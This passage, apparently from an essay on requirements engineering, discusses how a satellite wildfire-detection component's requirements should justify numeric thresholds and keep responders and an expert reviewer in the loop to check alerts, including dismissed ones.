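A precise requirement can also be wrong. The figure of 52 still comes from national data and has no good justification for Oregon. A limit of 100 square metres is easy to test, but it is a bad limit if crews need to arrive when a fire is half that size. The vague wording at least left room for someone to notice the problem later, but a number in a signed requirement can discourage people from asking where it came from. The team should record the reason next to each number and name the person who can change it.

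### What stays with the responders

The rewritten requirements call for the component to detect burning vegetation, not to recognise a wildfire. After a correct alert, someone on the ground must still find out whether the fire is under control. Hawkins and colleagues also leave the choice of response to the fire service, which would consider how many fires are in an area, how far apart they are and how far they are from the crews' base. No one can settle those questions from satellite images, and the answers change as crews move.

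The expert's review of alerts needs its own requirement, because the hazard is a missed or false emergency. For example, the service could require the expert to assess 95% of alerts within 15 minutes and to dismiss no more than 1% of the fires that were out of control at the time. The labels for this test would come from permits, calls to landowners and crew reports, which may include what the satellite can't see. Someone would also have to follow up a sample of the dismissed alerts, because no crew is sent to check them, so crew reports wouldn't reveal a mistake.

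The expert's answer can also become outdated. A stubble burn may be under control when the expert dismisses the alert, then escape an hour later when the wind changes. The component and the expert would both have been right, so the service also needs a rule for when to look at a dismissed fire again.
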